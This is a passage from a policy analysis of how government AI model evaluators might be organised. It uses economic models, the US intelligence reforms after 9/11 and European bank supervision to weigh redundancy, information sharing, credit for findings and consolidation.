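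Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, looks at the same problem from the position of an official who decides how many agencies should have a task. The agencies choose how hard to work or which policy to follow, and they may want something different from what the official wants. Ting finds that:

- Several agencies can help an official whose aims differ from theirs.
- They help less if even one agency already has aims close to the official's.
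- In that case several agencies may achieve less than one, because each leaves the work to the others.
- The official may not need a second agency at all if the official can take the task away from the first.

An official who fears that CAISI is too friendly to developers would therefore have more reason to want a second evaluator than an official who trusts it. The last result is also relevant to CAISI, since the White House has shown that it can move tasks between agencies. But the threat of losing a task only improves an evaluator's work if the official can tell when the work is poor. With a single evaluator, poor work may be hard to detect until something goes wrong.

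*Information Acquisition* (Stephenson, 2011) describes an exception to the problem of reduced effort for pieces of information that are worth much more together than apart. For example, to judge whether a model threatens power stations, an official needs to know both whether the model can write a working attack and whether real power stations use the vulnerable equipment.

In Stephenson's numerical example, two pieces of information are together worth 10 to everyone involved, one alone is worth 3, and each takes effort worth 6 to obtain. A single agency responsible for both would put in 12 to gain 10, or 6 to gain 3, so it obtains neither. If two agencies are responsible for one piece each, each can put in 6 to raise the value from 3 to 10, if it expects the other to do its part. If they don't trust each other to do the work, both may still do nothing. That problem disappears if one goes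 first and the other can see that it has. CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories might therefore work harder on different parts of a question than on the same part.

Disagreement can also motivate people. Stephenson gives the example of three judges who each value a correct decision at 100 and can learn the right answer for effort worth 40. If all three think there is a 75 per cent chance that the lower court was right, each expects 75 from agreeing and 60 from checking, so nobody checks. A judge who thinks the chance is only 25 per cent expects 25 from going along with the others and 60 from checking, and so does check. A government whose evaluators all expect new models to be safe may likewise get little careful testing from any of them.

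Stephenson concedes that people who benefit from looking well informed may work harder when they have more rivals, but expects the temptation to rely on others to be stronger in most settings. AI evaluators may be closer to the exception, because they depend on credit for money and access. Competition for that credit gives them a reason to look for findings, though it also tempts them to hide what they find.

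Sagan likewise argued that more guards may not make a nuclear site safer. Bunn's reply, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, described further drawbacks, including damage to the guards' morale, and cited some evidence of them at American nuclear plants after September 11. But Bunn also noted that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They do not show that extra guards bring no substantial benefit, and similar arguments do not show that about extra evaluators either.

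### Why divided information makes capture harder

A regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to oversee has been "captured". In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) argue that a government can reduce the risk of capture by splitting regulatory tasks, and the means of monitoring a company, among several regulators. They assume that the regulators are self-interested and may make private deals with the company.

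An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A company's AI model may have a hacking flaw, a biology flaw or both. The company loses 10 if the government learns of one flaw and 14 if it learns of both.

1. A single evaluator discovers both flaws. Its silence is worth 14 to the company, so the government has to offer the evaluator at least 14 to make honesty the better choice.
2. The government now gives the hacking tests to one evaluator and the biology tests to another. The hacking evaluator finds a flaw but doesn't know what the other has found.
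3. If the model has no biology flaw, the hacking evaluator's silence saves the company 10. If it has one and the biology evaluator reports it, silence saves the company only 4.
4. A hacking evaluator that wants an offer the company is certain to accept can therefore ask for no more than 4.
5. The biology evaluator is in the same position. The government can keep each of them honest with a reward of 4, or 8 in total instead of 14.

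The fourth step matters most because an evaluator willing to risk a refusal might ask for 10, and the government would then have to offer more. Laffont and Martimort's result likewise holds only for offers that the company accepts whatever its circumstances.

Overlap makes silence about a flaw harder to obtain, because the developer has to win over everyone who might find it. Early access to the next model or the prospect of a job at the developer is a more plausible bribe than money, and neither requires an explicit deal. This reason for overlap is simpler than Laffont and Martimort's argument, which supports dividing tasks, whereas overlapping evaluators may do the same task.

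Neither arrangement helps much against a superior who can silence every evaluator at once. The White House could order both CAISI and the NSA to stay silent. It has no such authority over UK AISI, although it can ask developers to withhold their models from the institute.

Early sharing between evaluators could undo some of the protection. If the biology evaluator told the hacking evaluator that it had found nothing, the hacking evaluator would know its own silence was worth 10. Separate reports to the government avoid this risk.

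### The price of sharing early

Evaluators that exchange methods before a test can each do better work, but they also become more likely to overlook the same things. Suppose two evaluators with independent errors would each miss a danger with probability 0.2, so the chance that both miss it is 0.04. Suppose also that exchanging methods lowers each evaluator's probability of missing it to 0.15 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. The chance that both miss it is then 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.086, which is more than twice what it was before the exchange.

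At that correlation, each evaluator's chance of a miss would have to fall below about 0.074 for the exchange to make the pair safer. Early sharing compares better if the evaluators already had similar blind spots. With an initial correlation of 0.3, the probability that both missed the danger would be 0.088 even without the exchange, so the exchange would do no harm.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture". She thinks duplication can be important in a new field and that several institutes should scrutinise some results and methods. She also sees a risk of lock-in, because an institute may find its strategy harder to correct after persuading others to adopt it.

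### Test first, exchange later

Evaluators can keep most of their independence and still learn from each other if they share at the right time. They could work in this order:

1. The evaluators agree on the question, the deadline and what counts as success. They don't discuss prompts or tools.
2. Each tests the model separately, with its own methods.
3. Each writes down its result, its settings and how confident it is, and gives a dated copy to the official who will use it.
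4. Only then do they exchange results, followed by methods and logs as far as the rules allow.
5. They investigate any disagreement, if possible by trying each other's methods, and report both the original and the revised results.

The written record prevents an evaluator from quietly adjusting its score to match that of a more respected one. The official should also see the original results, because two evaluators that agree only after talking provide weaker evidence than two that agreed beforehand.

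Two evaluators may disagree by chance. If one evaluator's model solves 12 of 40 exercises and the other's solves 20 of a different 40 of similar difficulty, a gap at least that large would arise by luck about one time in 15. If the gap persists after more attempts, the evaluators should look for its cause. In the network's second joint exercise, comparing human and automated grading exposed a weakness in the automated grader.

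The record could also reduce withholding, because it shows who found what and when. In the earlier example of rivalry, a body that shared a finding lost 3 in credit without waiting, but only 0.5 if it waited two months for its own report. A dated record might protect its credit equally well within two weeks. If the safety gain is still 1.8 by then, sharing yields 8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.8 = 8.8, compared with 8 for silence and 8.2 for the two-month wait. This works only if the official reads the record and gives credit accordingly. A body could also leave its best finding out of the record, though it would then have no proof that it was first.

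#### What it costs

Separate testing takes longer. Suppose a developer gives two agencies a model for 30 days. If they test it for 16 days and spend another 7 comparing results, the developer has one week left for repairs. An evaluator that discovers a grave danger on the third day should warn the official and the developer immediately, but it can let the other evaluator finish its test without knowing. If the developer repairs the model before that test ends, it should keep the original available so the other evaluator can finish testing the same version.

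Duplicate testing also takes more staff, since two teams may spend days finding the same useful prompt. A centre as small as CAISI could end up testing fewer models as a result. Governments could limit full duplication to the most serious risks and have a second evaluator repeat only a sample of the other tests.

Developers have to support two sets of tests, answer similar questions twice and perhaps negotiate two sets of confidentiality terms. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that its proposed assessor would take time and resources, but considers the burden manageable because the research centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. A foreign institute or a small private evaluator is less likely to have these. A developer that finds the burden too heavy may admit fewer testers, leaving evaluators to compete for access.

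## What consolidation does to the incentive to share

Consolidation means merging evaluators or placing them under one head who controls their work and information. It would spare developers much duplicate testing, and it should make teams more willing to help each other because they would no longer compete as separate bodies. However, a team that gets less credit for its discoveries has less reason to look for them, and a single head can stop an unwelcome finding from being shared.

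### What a merger changes

Suppose the White House merged CAISI with the NSA's model-testing team. Four things would change at once:

- Credit for a discovery would go to the merged body, whichever team made it.
- One head could order both teams to hand over their logs, and could punish a team that refused.
- Both teams' reports would belong to the same agency, so originator control would no longer keep them apart. Staff would still need clearances.
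- The White House would hear from one body instead of two.

Consolidation pools credit, which weakens the motive to withhold information. It also puts the evaluation bodies under someone who can give them orders, which makes withholding riskier, and under common ownership, which removes a legal obstacle to sharing. Consolidation also eliminates a separate route to the White House, but this does not encourage sharing.

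A government can make some of these changes without a merger. Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered agencies to send test results to CAISI within 30 days but left the agencies separate. So if sharing improves after a merger, the cause may be a rule that the government could have issued without one.

A merger would not make dangerous techniques safe to circulate. A developer's nondisclosure terms might cover the whole merged body or only the staff who run the test, depending on the wording. The merged body could also share less with outsiders. If the NSA's rules applied to all of the merged body's work, a result that CAISI could previously have sent to UK AISI might first need a declassification review.

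### Sharing more, searching less

The earlier invented example began after a body had made a finding, which it kept because keeping it was worth 8 and sharing it only 6.5. Now suppose a search takes effort worth 3.5 and succeeds half the time. A separate body that keeps what it finds can expect 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is more than the effort, so it searches.

After a merger, the finder's team gets credit worth 4 whether or not it tells the other team. Sharing the finding brings the total to 4 + 2 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the team would share. But a search is now worth only 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75, less than the effort it takes, so the team doesn't search and has nothing to share.

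The merger leaves the public worse off in this example, because nobody looks for the weakness afterwards. Before the merger, the official learned of the weakness half the time, since the body that found it told the official while hiding it from its rival.

The result depends mainly on how much credit the finder's team keeps.

| Arrangement | Credit if it withholds | Credit if it shares | Withholding yields | Sharing yields | A search is worth | What the team does |
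|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 4 | Searches and withholds |
| Merged, half the credit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.75 | Does not search |
| Merged, three quarters of the credit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 3.75 | Searches and shares |
| Merged, but the teams still compete | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | Does not search, and would withhold |

The team searches and shares once its credit reaches 5.5, or about 70 per cent of what it had before. A head might be able to give it that much credit by naming the finders in every report.

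With credit of 4, the team would still search if it expected to succeed more than about 64 per cent of the time, or if the danger were grave enough for it to value the safety gain at more than 3.5 instead of 2. A merger therefore discourages difficult searches and searches for moderate dangers. It could also make searching easier, because the teams can pool computers and prompts. If that brought the effort below 2.75, the problem would disappear.

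The example also assumes that the head cannot tell how hard a team has looked, since otherwise the head would simply order the search. In practice, logs record which tests a team ran, but only an expert can judge whether the team tried the most promising prompts. Salaried testers would probably still run the standard tests but give up sooner on the rest.

### When testers dislike what the head will do

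A team may also search less because it disagrees with what its superiors would do with a finding. Carletti, Dell’Ariccia and Marquez modelled this problem for bank supervision in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (2017; final version in *Management Science*, 2021). In their model, a central authority decides whether to act against a bank, but local supervisors gather the information.

They assume that the local supervisor always passes on truthfully whatever it learns. Withholding is therefore impossible in the model, and centralisation can change only how hard the supervisor looks. The model works as follows:

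1. A bank has capital *k*, a number between 0 and 1, and borrows the rest of its funds, 1 − *k*, from depositors. It chooses *q*, the chance that its investments pay off. Safer investments earn less when they succeed.
2. The bank does not bear the full loss if it fails, so it takes too much risk. In the paper's main numerical example, a bank left alone chooses *q* = (1.5 + *k*)/3. That is 0.5 for a bank with no capital and about 0.83 for one with no deposits.
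3. Meanwhile, the local supervisor chooses how hard to inspect. Its effort is the probability that it learns the bank's capital and risk.
4. If the inspection succeeds, whoever is in charge decides whether to take over the bank and make its investments safer. The bank can resist through lobbying or the courts, and in the example a takeover succeeds one time in five.
5. Banks foresee all this. Those slightly below the required standard become safer to meet it, while those far below take their chances.

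A takeover also has a cost for the supervisor, such as damage to its reputation or the loss of a national champion. The local supervisor puts this cost at 0.25. With the example's numbers, a takeover of a bank with capital *k* is then worth

0.375 × (1 − *k*)² − 0.25

to the local supervisor. For a bank with no capital this is 0.125. It falls to zero at a capital of about 0.18 and is negative above that, at about −0.07 for a bank with capital of 0.3.

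A local supervisor that makes its own decisions leaves the better-capitalised banks alone, so the negative values don't affect it. But a central authority that considers takeovers less costly will order some that the local supervisor opposes. The local supervisor can prevent these takeovers only by not discovering anything, so it has a reason to inspect less.

But a higher standard also leads more banks to risk being caught, including some that the local supervisor does want to catch. If the two supervisors nearly agree, this effect outweighs the opposing one, and inspections increase.

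| Who decides | Cost it puts on a takeover | Chance that an inspection succeeds | Average chance that a bank's investments pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 66.7% |
| Local supervisor | 0.25 | 4.1% | 66.9% |
| Central authority, slightly tougher | 0.20 | 5.4% | 67.0% |
| Central authority, much tougher | 0.126 | 1.5%, or none | 66.8%, or 66.7% |
| Central authority, softer | 0.30 | 2.1% | 66.8% |

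The paper gives the figures for the local supervisor and the much tougher authority, and the rows for 0.20 and 0.30 follow from its formulas. The differences in the last column are small, so their direction matters more than their size.

When the authority is much tougher, the model has more than one possible outcome. In the worst, the local supervisor stops inspecting and banks behave as if nobody supervised them. The authority would then do better to hand the whole decision back to the local supervisor. If inspections fall only to 1.5 per cent, the authority still prefers to keep control, because its stricter standard makes up for the missing inspections.

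Carletti and colleagues also consider an authority that assigns a higher cost to bank failures instead of a lower cost to takeovers. This authority wants safer investments after each takeover than the local supervisor does, so even a takeover they both support is worth less to the local supervisor. In their example for this case, the chance of a successful inspection falls from 3.7 to 3.1 per cent.

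A head who is more lenient than the testers may be just as relevant for AI evaluators. Critics of the White House's influence over CAISI fear that officials will mute findings to please the industry. Testers who expect their head to ignore a serious weakness have less reason to spend a week looking for it. Testers might also hold back if they think a model's modest hacking skill calls for a quiet fix but expect the head to block the model for months.

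The effect that increases inspections is less likely to help with AI evaluation. It depends on banks that break the standard but remain under supervision, whereas a US developer that finds an evaluator too tough can stop offering its models for evaluation.

Companies may also hide more from a strict supervisor. *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (2017) presents a model in which local supervisors are more lenient, so banks have less reason to hide information from them. Joint supervision by local and central supervisors can then work best, with more weight on the central supervisor when a bank's failure would do more harm across borders. A developer might likewise be more open with a small technical institute than with a body that can restrict its model.

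### Rivalry inside the merged body

A merger ends the competition between two organisations, but their staff may keep competing as departments. PepsiCo's restaurant chains and the Drug Enforcement Administration's regions withheld information from colleagues in the same organisation. In the last row of the credit table above, a team that shares loses credit worth 2 to the other team, which is enough to make it withhold information even after the merger.

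Teams in a merged body might compete for promotions, computing time and the head's attention. A merger can even create rivalry between teams that used to have separate budgets, because they would have to ask the same head for money.

The head could make searching worthwhile again in the merged body with half the credit by offering a bonus of 2 for each discovery, which would raise the value of a search to 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75. But if the two teams compete for a single bonus, each has a reason to hide a promising lead until it has proved the weakness. The head could reduce this secrecy by splitting the bonus between the team that proves the weakness and whoever supplied the lead, though that brings back the question of how much each deserves.

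Bank supervisors have tried to prevent such divisions by mixing their staff. Carletti and colleagues describe how officials of the European Central Bank (ECB) lead inspection teams drawn from several countries. In the United States, federal and state supervisors inspect some banks in alternate years, and staff from different parts of the Federal Reserve meet weekly to exchange information about the largest ones. When evaluators test a model together, they have fewer findings to withhold from one another. Carletti and colleagues note that many of these banking measures are probably expensive.

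### US intelligence after September 11

The American intelligence reform of 2004 is a test of partial consolidation. The 9/11 Commission had found that the agencies' "confederated structure" left it unclear who was in charge of the intelligence effort. A joint congressional inquiry had criticised the lack of collaboration between agencies and the absence of a central counterterrorism database.

In response, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which made the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) the main organisation for analysing and integrating what the government knew about terrorism. The CIA, FBI and NSA remained separate and kept their own analysts.

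On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit, but the bomb failed to explode. His father had already warned American officials in Nigeria. After a closed hearing, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that CIA material and intercepted communications "never reached the proper places".

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 failures, about half of which were failures to search for information or to connect it. For instance, one CIA office searched too narrowly for Abdulmutallab's name. The NCTC's watchlisting office entered him in its general database but did no further research, because it normally just processed what it received.

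Other failures did concern sharing:

- The CIA did not send out a key report until after the attack. The committee recommended that agencies keep critical work going when staff are temporarily deployed elsewhere, which suggests that an absence caused the delay.
- Reports on Abdulmutallab did not reach every CIA office that needed them. The committee found "no intent to limit access".
- An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because someone had set up her computer profile wrongly.

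None of these explanations involves rivalry, though most of the committee's report is classified. Two of the three failures happened inside a single agency, where a merger would have made no difference.

The Director of National Intelligence, Dennis Blair, told Congress that the agencies had shared their intelligence but failed to "connect, integrate, and understand" it. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr rejected this account in a separate statement, pointing out that some of the same errors had been made before September 11. But they wrote that the CIA and the NCTC both had access to all the relevant reports, which supports Blair's account of those two agencies.

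Senators Chambliss and Burr complained mainly about responsibility. The NCTC had told the committee that "no one entity" was solely responsible for connecting the reports. Nobody at the NCTC had the job of following every threat, and its daily threat reports covered only the most serious ones. The senators valued overlapping analysis as a check, but thought one agency had to be answerable for the result.

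This partly resembles the merged body in the illustration, where teams are willing to share but nobody searches, but the committee blamed the NCTC's staffing and organisation and did not discuss credit. The NCTC could see everyone's files and still overlooked the threat, so access alone was not enough.

#### The high-risk list

Progress on sharing was slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, kept terrorism-related information sharing on its list of federal activities at high risk of going wrong for years. GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* explained that the government faced "formidable challenges" in analysing such information and passing it on in a timely, accurate and useful form. GAO removed the subject from the list on 15 February 2017, more than 12 years after the reform (GAO, 2017).

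By then, agencies had completed nine planned actions that addressed the auditors' concerns, though GAO still saw "some risk". Completed plans are only indirect evidence of what agencies tell each other. When GAO later described the improvement, it credited a law that required the President to set up an Information Sharing Environment, through which agency leaders agreed on policies, procedures and technology. The agencies using this system remained separate, so the progress is at best weak evidence for mergers.

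The American record can't show the effect of consolidation alone. In the years after September 11, the government also removed legal barriers, bought new technology and told managers to reward sharing. Terrorism had become a priority for every agency, and there was no similar group of agencies without the reforms to compare them with. Inquiries also follow disasters and near-disasters, so successful sharing leaves much less of a public record.

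### European bank supervision

The euro area offers better evidence because only some banks changed supervisor. In November 2014, the ECB took over direct supervision of about 130 banks through the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). A bank qualified if it had more than €30 billion in assets or was very large relative to its home economy. National authorities kept supervising the rest.

Economists had reasons to expect consolidation to produce better information. *The architecture of supervision*, a 2019 ECB working paper, argues that common rules and standardised data reduce the gap between what banks and supervisors know. Banks also have fewer opportunities to exploit differences between national supervisors.

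Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, tested the effects in Germany by studying 43 banks that use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. Twenty-nine moved to the SSM and 14 stayed with the German authorities. A riskier loan gets a higher risk weight, so the bank must hold more capital against it. Supervisors approve and monitor the models, so they can press a bank to raise its estimates.

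German companies often borrow from several banks. Haselmann and colleagues could therefore compare what two banks reported about the same company in the same quarter, when one bank had moved to the SSM and the other had not. If the company itself became riskier, both banks' estimates should have risen. The study covers 2008 to 2017, and its main equation is

*y* = bank–company effect + company–quarter effect + δ × (after the SSM began) × (SSM bank) + error.

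Here *y* is the risk weight or another measure of the loan's risk. The first two terms remove lasting features of the relationship and changes in the company's condition. δ is the extra change at the banks that moved.

Risk weights rose by 7.1 percentage points more at the SSM banks, with no matching difference in actual loan losses, so the ECB seems to have demanded more capital for the same risk. Before the change, larger banks had reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same companies, even though their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. The change also corrected this bias, and the gap in reported risk disappeared.

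#### Fairer treatment, less information

Haselmann and colleagues also measured how well the banks' models separated companies that later defaulted from those that did not, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Banks | Before the SSM | After the SSM began |
|---|---|---|
| Larger banks that moved to the SSM | 0.634 | 0.614 |
| Smaller banks that stayed with German supervisors | 0.518 | 0.585 |

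The larger banks' models became slightly less accurate while the smaller banks' models improved. The larger banks also gave companies more similar default estimates than before. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the central supervisor treats banks more equally but knows less about them.

The evidence for equal treatment is stronger than the evidence for lost information. The accuracy scores measure the banks' models, and a supervisor can know things the models don't capture. Asking banks to be cautious about every borrower would also bring their estimates closer together, even if the ECB was well informed. The larger banks' models were also still more accurate than the smaller banks'.

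The study does not measure sharing between supervisors. National officials may have passed on everything they knew to colleagues who understood German companies less well. They may also have inspected less thoroughly, as in Carletti and colleagues' model, or withheld information. Any of these could produce the same scores.

The staffing of supervisory teams made a difference. The ECB initially lacked staff, so the teams supervising its smaller banks consisted mostly of national supervisors under a foreign coordinator. When Haselmann and colleagues excluded those banks, the rise in risk weights grew from 7.1 to 8.4 percentage points. In a narrower comparison of similarly large banks, risk weights rose 2.2 points more at banks with fewer German supervisors on their teams. A reorganisation may therefore change little if the same people keep doing the work.

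Strict supervision also moved some of the risk to smaller banks under national supervisors. SSM banks cut their lending by about 10 per cent relative to smaller banks lending to the same companies. They cut back most on risky borrowers, which left the smaller banks with a larger share of the risky loans.

The comparison between banks makes this study better evidence about cause than the American record. The evidence is still imperfect because the banks that moved were much larger and the ECB had reviewed their assets before taking over, but the main result held when Haselmann and colleagues left out the largest banks or the period of that review. The SSM also introduced a new head, foreign staff and stricter expectations at the same time, so the study can't show which of these would matter if one AI evaluator merged with another.

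### Where AI evaluation differs

Banks can't escape supervision by withdrawing their cooperation, but CAISI and the NSA depend on AI developers to grant access voluntarily. A merged American body that became as strict as the ECB might therefore see fewer unreleased models. The EU AI Office's position is more like the ECB's.

Bank supervisors also learn fairly quickly whether their estimates were right, because companies repay their loans or default. A dangerous ability in an AI model may cause visible harm only years later, or never. The head of a merged evaluator would therefore find it harder to notice that the teams were searching less hard, which makes this a greater risk than in banking.

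Intelligence analysts had to pick out a few reports from thousands, and some only partly identified Abdulmutallab. AI evaluators deal with far fewer findings, and each one usually names the model it concerns. Sharing should therefore be easier for them to organise, and a merger would add less to what they could achieve by simply exchanging reports.

The relative size of the merging bodies could matter more. If CAISI joined a much larger security agency, the agency's head might give most of the staff and computing time to the agency's own priorities, such as hacking. The teams could then share everything they found and still learn much less about pathogens.

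### A single point of suppression

Two separate bodies can hide findings from each other while both report to the White House. If they merge, their single head can keep a finding from the officials who would act on it, even if the teams have shared it with each other.

The head of a consolidated body will often have good reasons to hold something back. Senior officials can't read every test result, and some alarming scores come from faulty tests. But if the head wrongly dismisses a finding, nobody else is responsible for reporting it. The June 2026 halt to CAISI's public reports showed how easily a few superiors can block one way of sharing findings, though CAISI's results could still reach other agencies at the time.

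The case of Abdulmutallab shows how a warning can fail to prompt action even when no one wants to hide it and a second agency has the power to act. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, US embassy officials in Nigeria recommended putting him on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided the evidence was too weak, partly because they believed the rules did not let them give extra weight to a report from the field. The State Department could have revoked his visa on its own authority, but that authority was of little use because the department relied on the intelligence agencies' assessment.

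Neither the committee nor Haselmann and colleagues described any deliberate suppression. Haselmann and colleagues found that centralisation ended the national supervisors' favourable treatment of large banks, which suggests that it can also protect against political or commercial pressure. *The architecture of supervision* similarly argues that a supervisor inside a central bank seems better shielded from politicians and the industry.

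That protection comes from the central bank's independence, which the White House office that reportedly now oversees CAISI lacks. If an administration had promised voters and investors that American models were safe, a head whom the President could fire at will would take a risk by saying they were not.

Even an independent head might hesitate to report the merged body's own mistakes. Suppose CAISI tests a model in March and finds no serious danger, and in May the NSA discovers that the model can hack into power stations. As a separate agency, the NSA would gain credit by reporting this. The head of a merged body would have to tell the White House that its earlier assessment was wrong.

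## Ways to reorganise AI evaluation

Governments can encourage AI evaluators to share information without merging the organisations. They can order separate bodies to exchange findings, set up a clearinghouse, form joint teams, accept one another's results or put one agency in the lead. A design that improves sharing can still fail if it leaves evaluators with too little reason to look for dangers.

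### A duty to share

In the invented example from the previous sections, a body that keeps a finding to itself earns credit worth 8. If it shares the finding, it loses credit worth 3 and puts in effort worth 0.5, but safety improves by an amount it values at 2. A search takes effort worth 3.5 and succeeds half the time.

Suppose the government orders both bodies to share and punishes either if it disobeys. A finding is then worth 5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6.5 to the finder, so a search is worth 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25. That is less than the effort it takes, so the body stops searching, as it did after the merger with pooled credit.

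If the finder keeps its full credit of 8 when it shares, a finding yields 8 + 2 − 0.5 = 9.5 and a search is worth 4.75. The body both searches and shares, and remains a separate evaluator with its own methods.

| Rule | Credit if it shares | A finding is worth | A search is worth | What the body does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, or a duty without penalties | 5 | 8, if kept | 4 | Searches and withholds |
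| Enforced duty, credit unprotected | 5 | 6.5 | 3.25 | Does not search |
| Enforced duty, credit partly protected | 6 | 7.5 | 3.75 | Searches and shares |
| Credit fully protected, with or without a duty | 8 | 9.5 | 4.75 | Searches and shares |

When a legal duty to share is enforced, the body searches only if sharing leaves it with credit of more than 5.5. If sharing leaves it with more than 6.5, it would share without being required to. The duty is therefore most useful when credit is between 5.5 and 6.5. Below 5.5, enforcing the duty stops the body from searching.

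Biden's 2024 memorandum resembled the first row of the table, because it required agencies to send their results to CAISI but set no penalty for failing to do so. A stricter version would have needed a way to credit the agency that found the danger.

The example leaves out the recipient, which may search less once it can count on its rival's findings. Protected credit also reduces this problem, because a body earns no credit for findings it only receives.

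### How to protect credit

The dated records described earlier could form a permanent register, kept by an inspector or a senior official. But a body could enter a vague claim on the first day, such as "may be able to attack industrial equipment", and later take credit for whatever anyone discovers, so the register should accept only entries with logs and enough detail for others to repeat the result. A body might also rush to enter a mistaken finding before its rival, so the register should record failed attempts to repeat a result next to the original claim.

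Reports can also name the body that found a weakness. System cards already do this for UK AISI, but developers write the cards and decide whom to mention. A body can get credit for a classified finding only among people with clearance. It is also hard to divide credit between the body that supplied a lead and the one that proved the weakness, as the Drug Enforcement Administration discovered with its regional offices. Naming both and saying what each did would help more than naming only one.

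Governments can also stop tying a body's budget to its being the only one that does a task, for example by giving it a multi-year spending plan like UK AISI's. However, a secure budget may weaken the body's motive to search for findings, and a budget that rewards the number of findings shared would encourage trivial reports. Rewarding findings that other bodies used would be better, but someone has to judge what was useful.

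All these methods depend on officials keeping their promises. A director who shares this year cannot be sure that next year's officials will consult the register. Partial protection may still be enough, since the volunteers in Herrera and colleagues' experiment mostly shared until nearly all of the reward depended on winning.

### Clearinghouses for findings

A clearinghouse collects findings from several evaluators and passes them on without replacing the evaluators. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for abilities that could threaten the public but might also help defenders. Developers, US agencies and other private organisations would exchange early information through it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that Congress assign this work to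 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and fund it. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before news of an ability leaks.

The bureau enforces export controls like those that restricted Mythos and Fable, so a developer might hesitate to report a dangerous ability to officials who could block foreign customers from using its model.

A clearinghouse that runs no tests does not compete with evaluators for discoveries, so it is well placed to keep the register of who gets credit for each finding. Evaluators can send it a finding only once, instead of negotiating with each recipient. It may also notice when two evaluators have each found part of the same problem.

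None of this gives an evaluation body much reason to share its best findings. The clearinghouse could share information only with bodies that contribute, but that would exclude small institutes that need warnings and have little to offer in return. The Frontier Model Forum has reported encouraging exchanges, but outsiders can't check them.

A store of every evaluation body's findings would also attract spies and give one office the power to stop findings from circulating. The clearinghouse could reduce both risks by holding only summaries and contact details. Recipients would then ask the body that made the finding for the full result, and that body could still refuse.

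### Joint teams

Bodies that test a model together cannot hide the results from one another, and the international network's exercises show that joint testing works well with public models. Partners can also build tests together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. It contains 600 chemistry questions about work that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

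Scale tested about 30 advanced models on DualChem, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent of the questions correctly. The models often answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions secret to protect the test, but it published the overall results and named who had worked on it, so both partners could get credit without releasing the questions. A partnership can also make a government evaluator's work public while the evaluator's own reports are on hold.

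However, an agency may send its less experienced testers and keep its best leads at home. The team's members also tend to use the same methods and have the same blind spots, unless they first test separately.

### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual acceptance, evaluators would rely on each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Developers would face fewer duplicate tests, and evaluators would have to show each other enough of their work for their results to be trusted.

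Accepting another evaluator's results saves work but removes a second check. If the second evaluator repeats a random quarter of the tests and accepts the rest, the overall probability of a miss is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.16, using the earlier chances of 0.2 for one evaluator and 0.04 for two independent ones. The direct gain is modest, but the first evaluator may also work more carefully if it doesn't know which tests the second will repeat.

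Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to systems and groups of agents (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An evaluator that accepts another's score therefore needs to know the settings used and may have to run extra tests for its own purposes.

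Certification could help evaluators decide whose work to trust. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for testing in critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify private firms that meet them. Tech Policy Press proposes that a fund for independent assessors check the assessors' track records and security, and approve an evolving set of evaluation methods. These checks show that an evaluator is competent, but not that a particular result is right.

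An institute that accepted a result from another country based only on a summary would face the cheap-talk problem again, and its own testers would lose practice.

### A lead agency

One option is for a lead agency to receive the other evaluators' results and present them to officials, while those evaluators remain separate. CAISI had much of this role in unclassified testing under the 2024 memorandum.

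Other agencies may search less if the lead agency gets the credit for their work. The lead agency also has little reason to send findings back, since it already hears from everyone. A coordinator that runs no tests would have less motive to withhold findings, but it would need access to the agencies' records. The new Super Intelligence Force could take on this role if the President gave it the power to see those records.

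Two proposals in Congress would put different agencies in charge of evaluating AI models. Senator Mark Warner's planned SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead testing and verification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would instead make the NSA responsible for reviews.

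MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains how the American AI Security Act would work:

1. The Commerce Department writes rules for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others.
2. Before a first release or a major change, the developer gives the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned use.
3. The NSA has 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and can take another 30.
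4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead.

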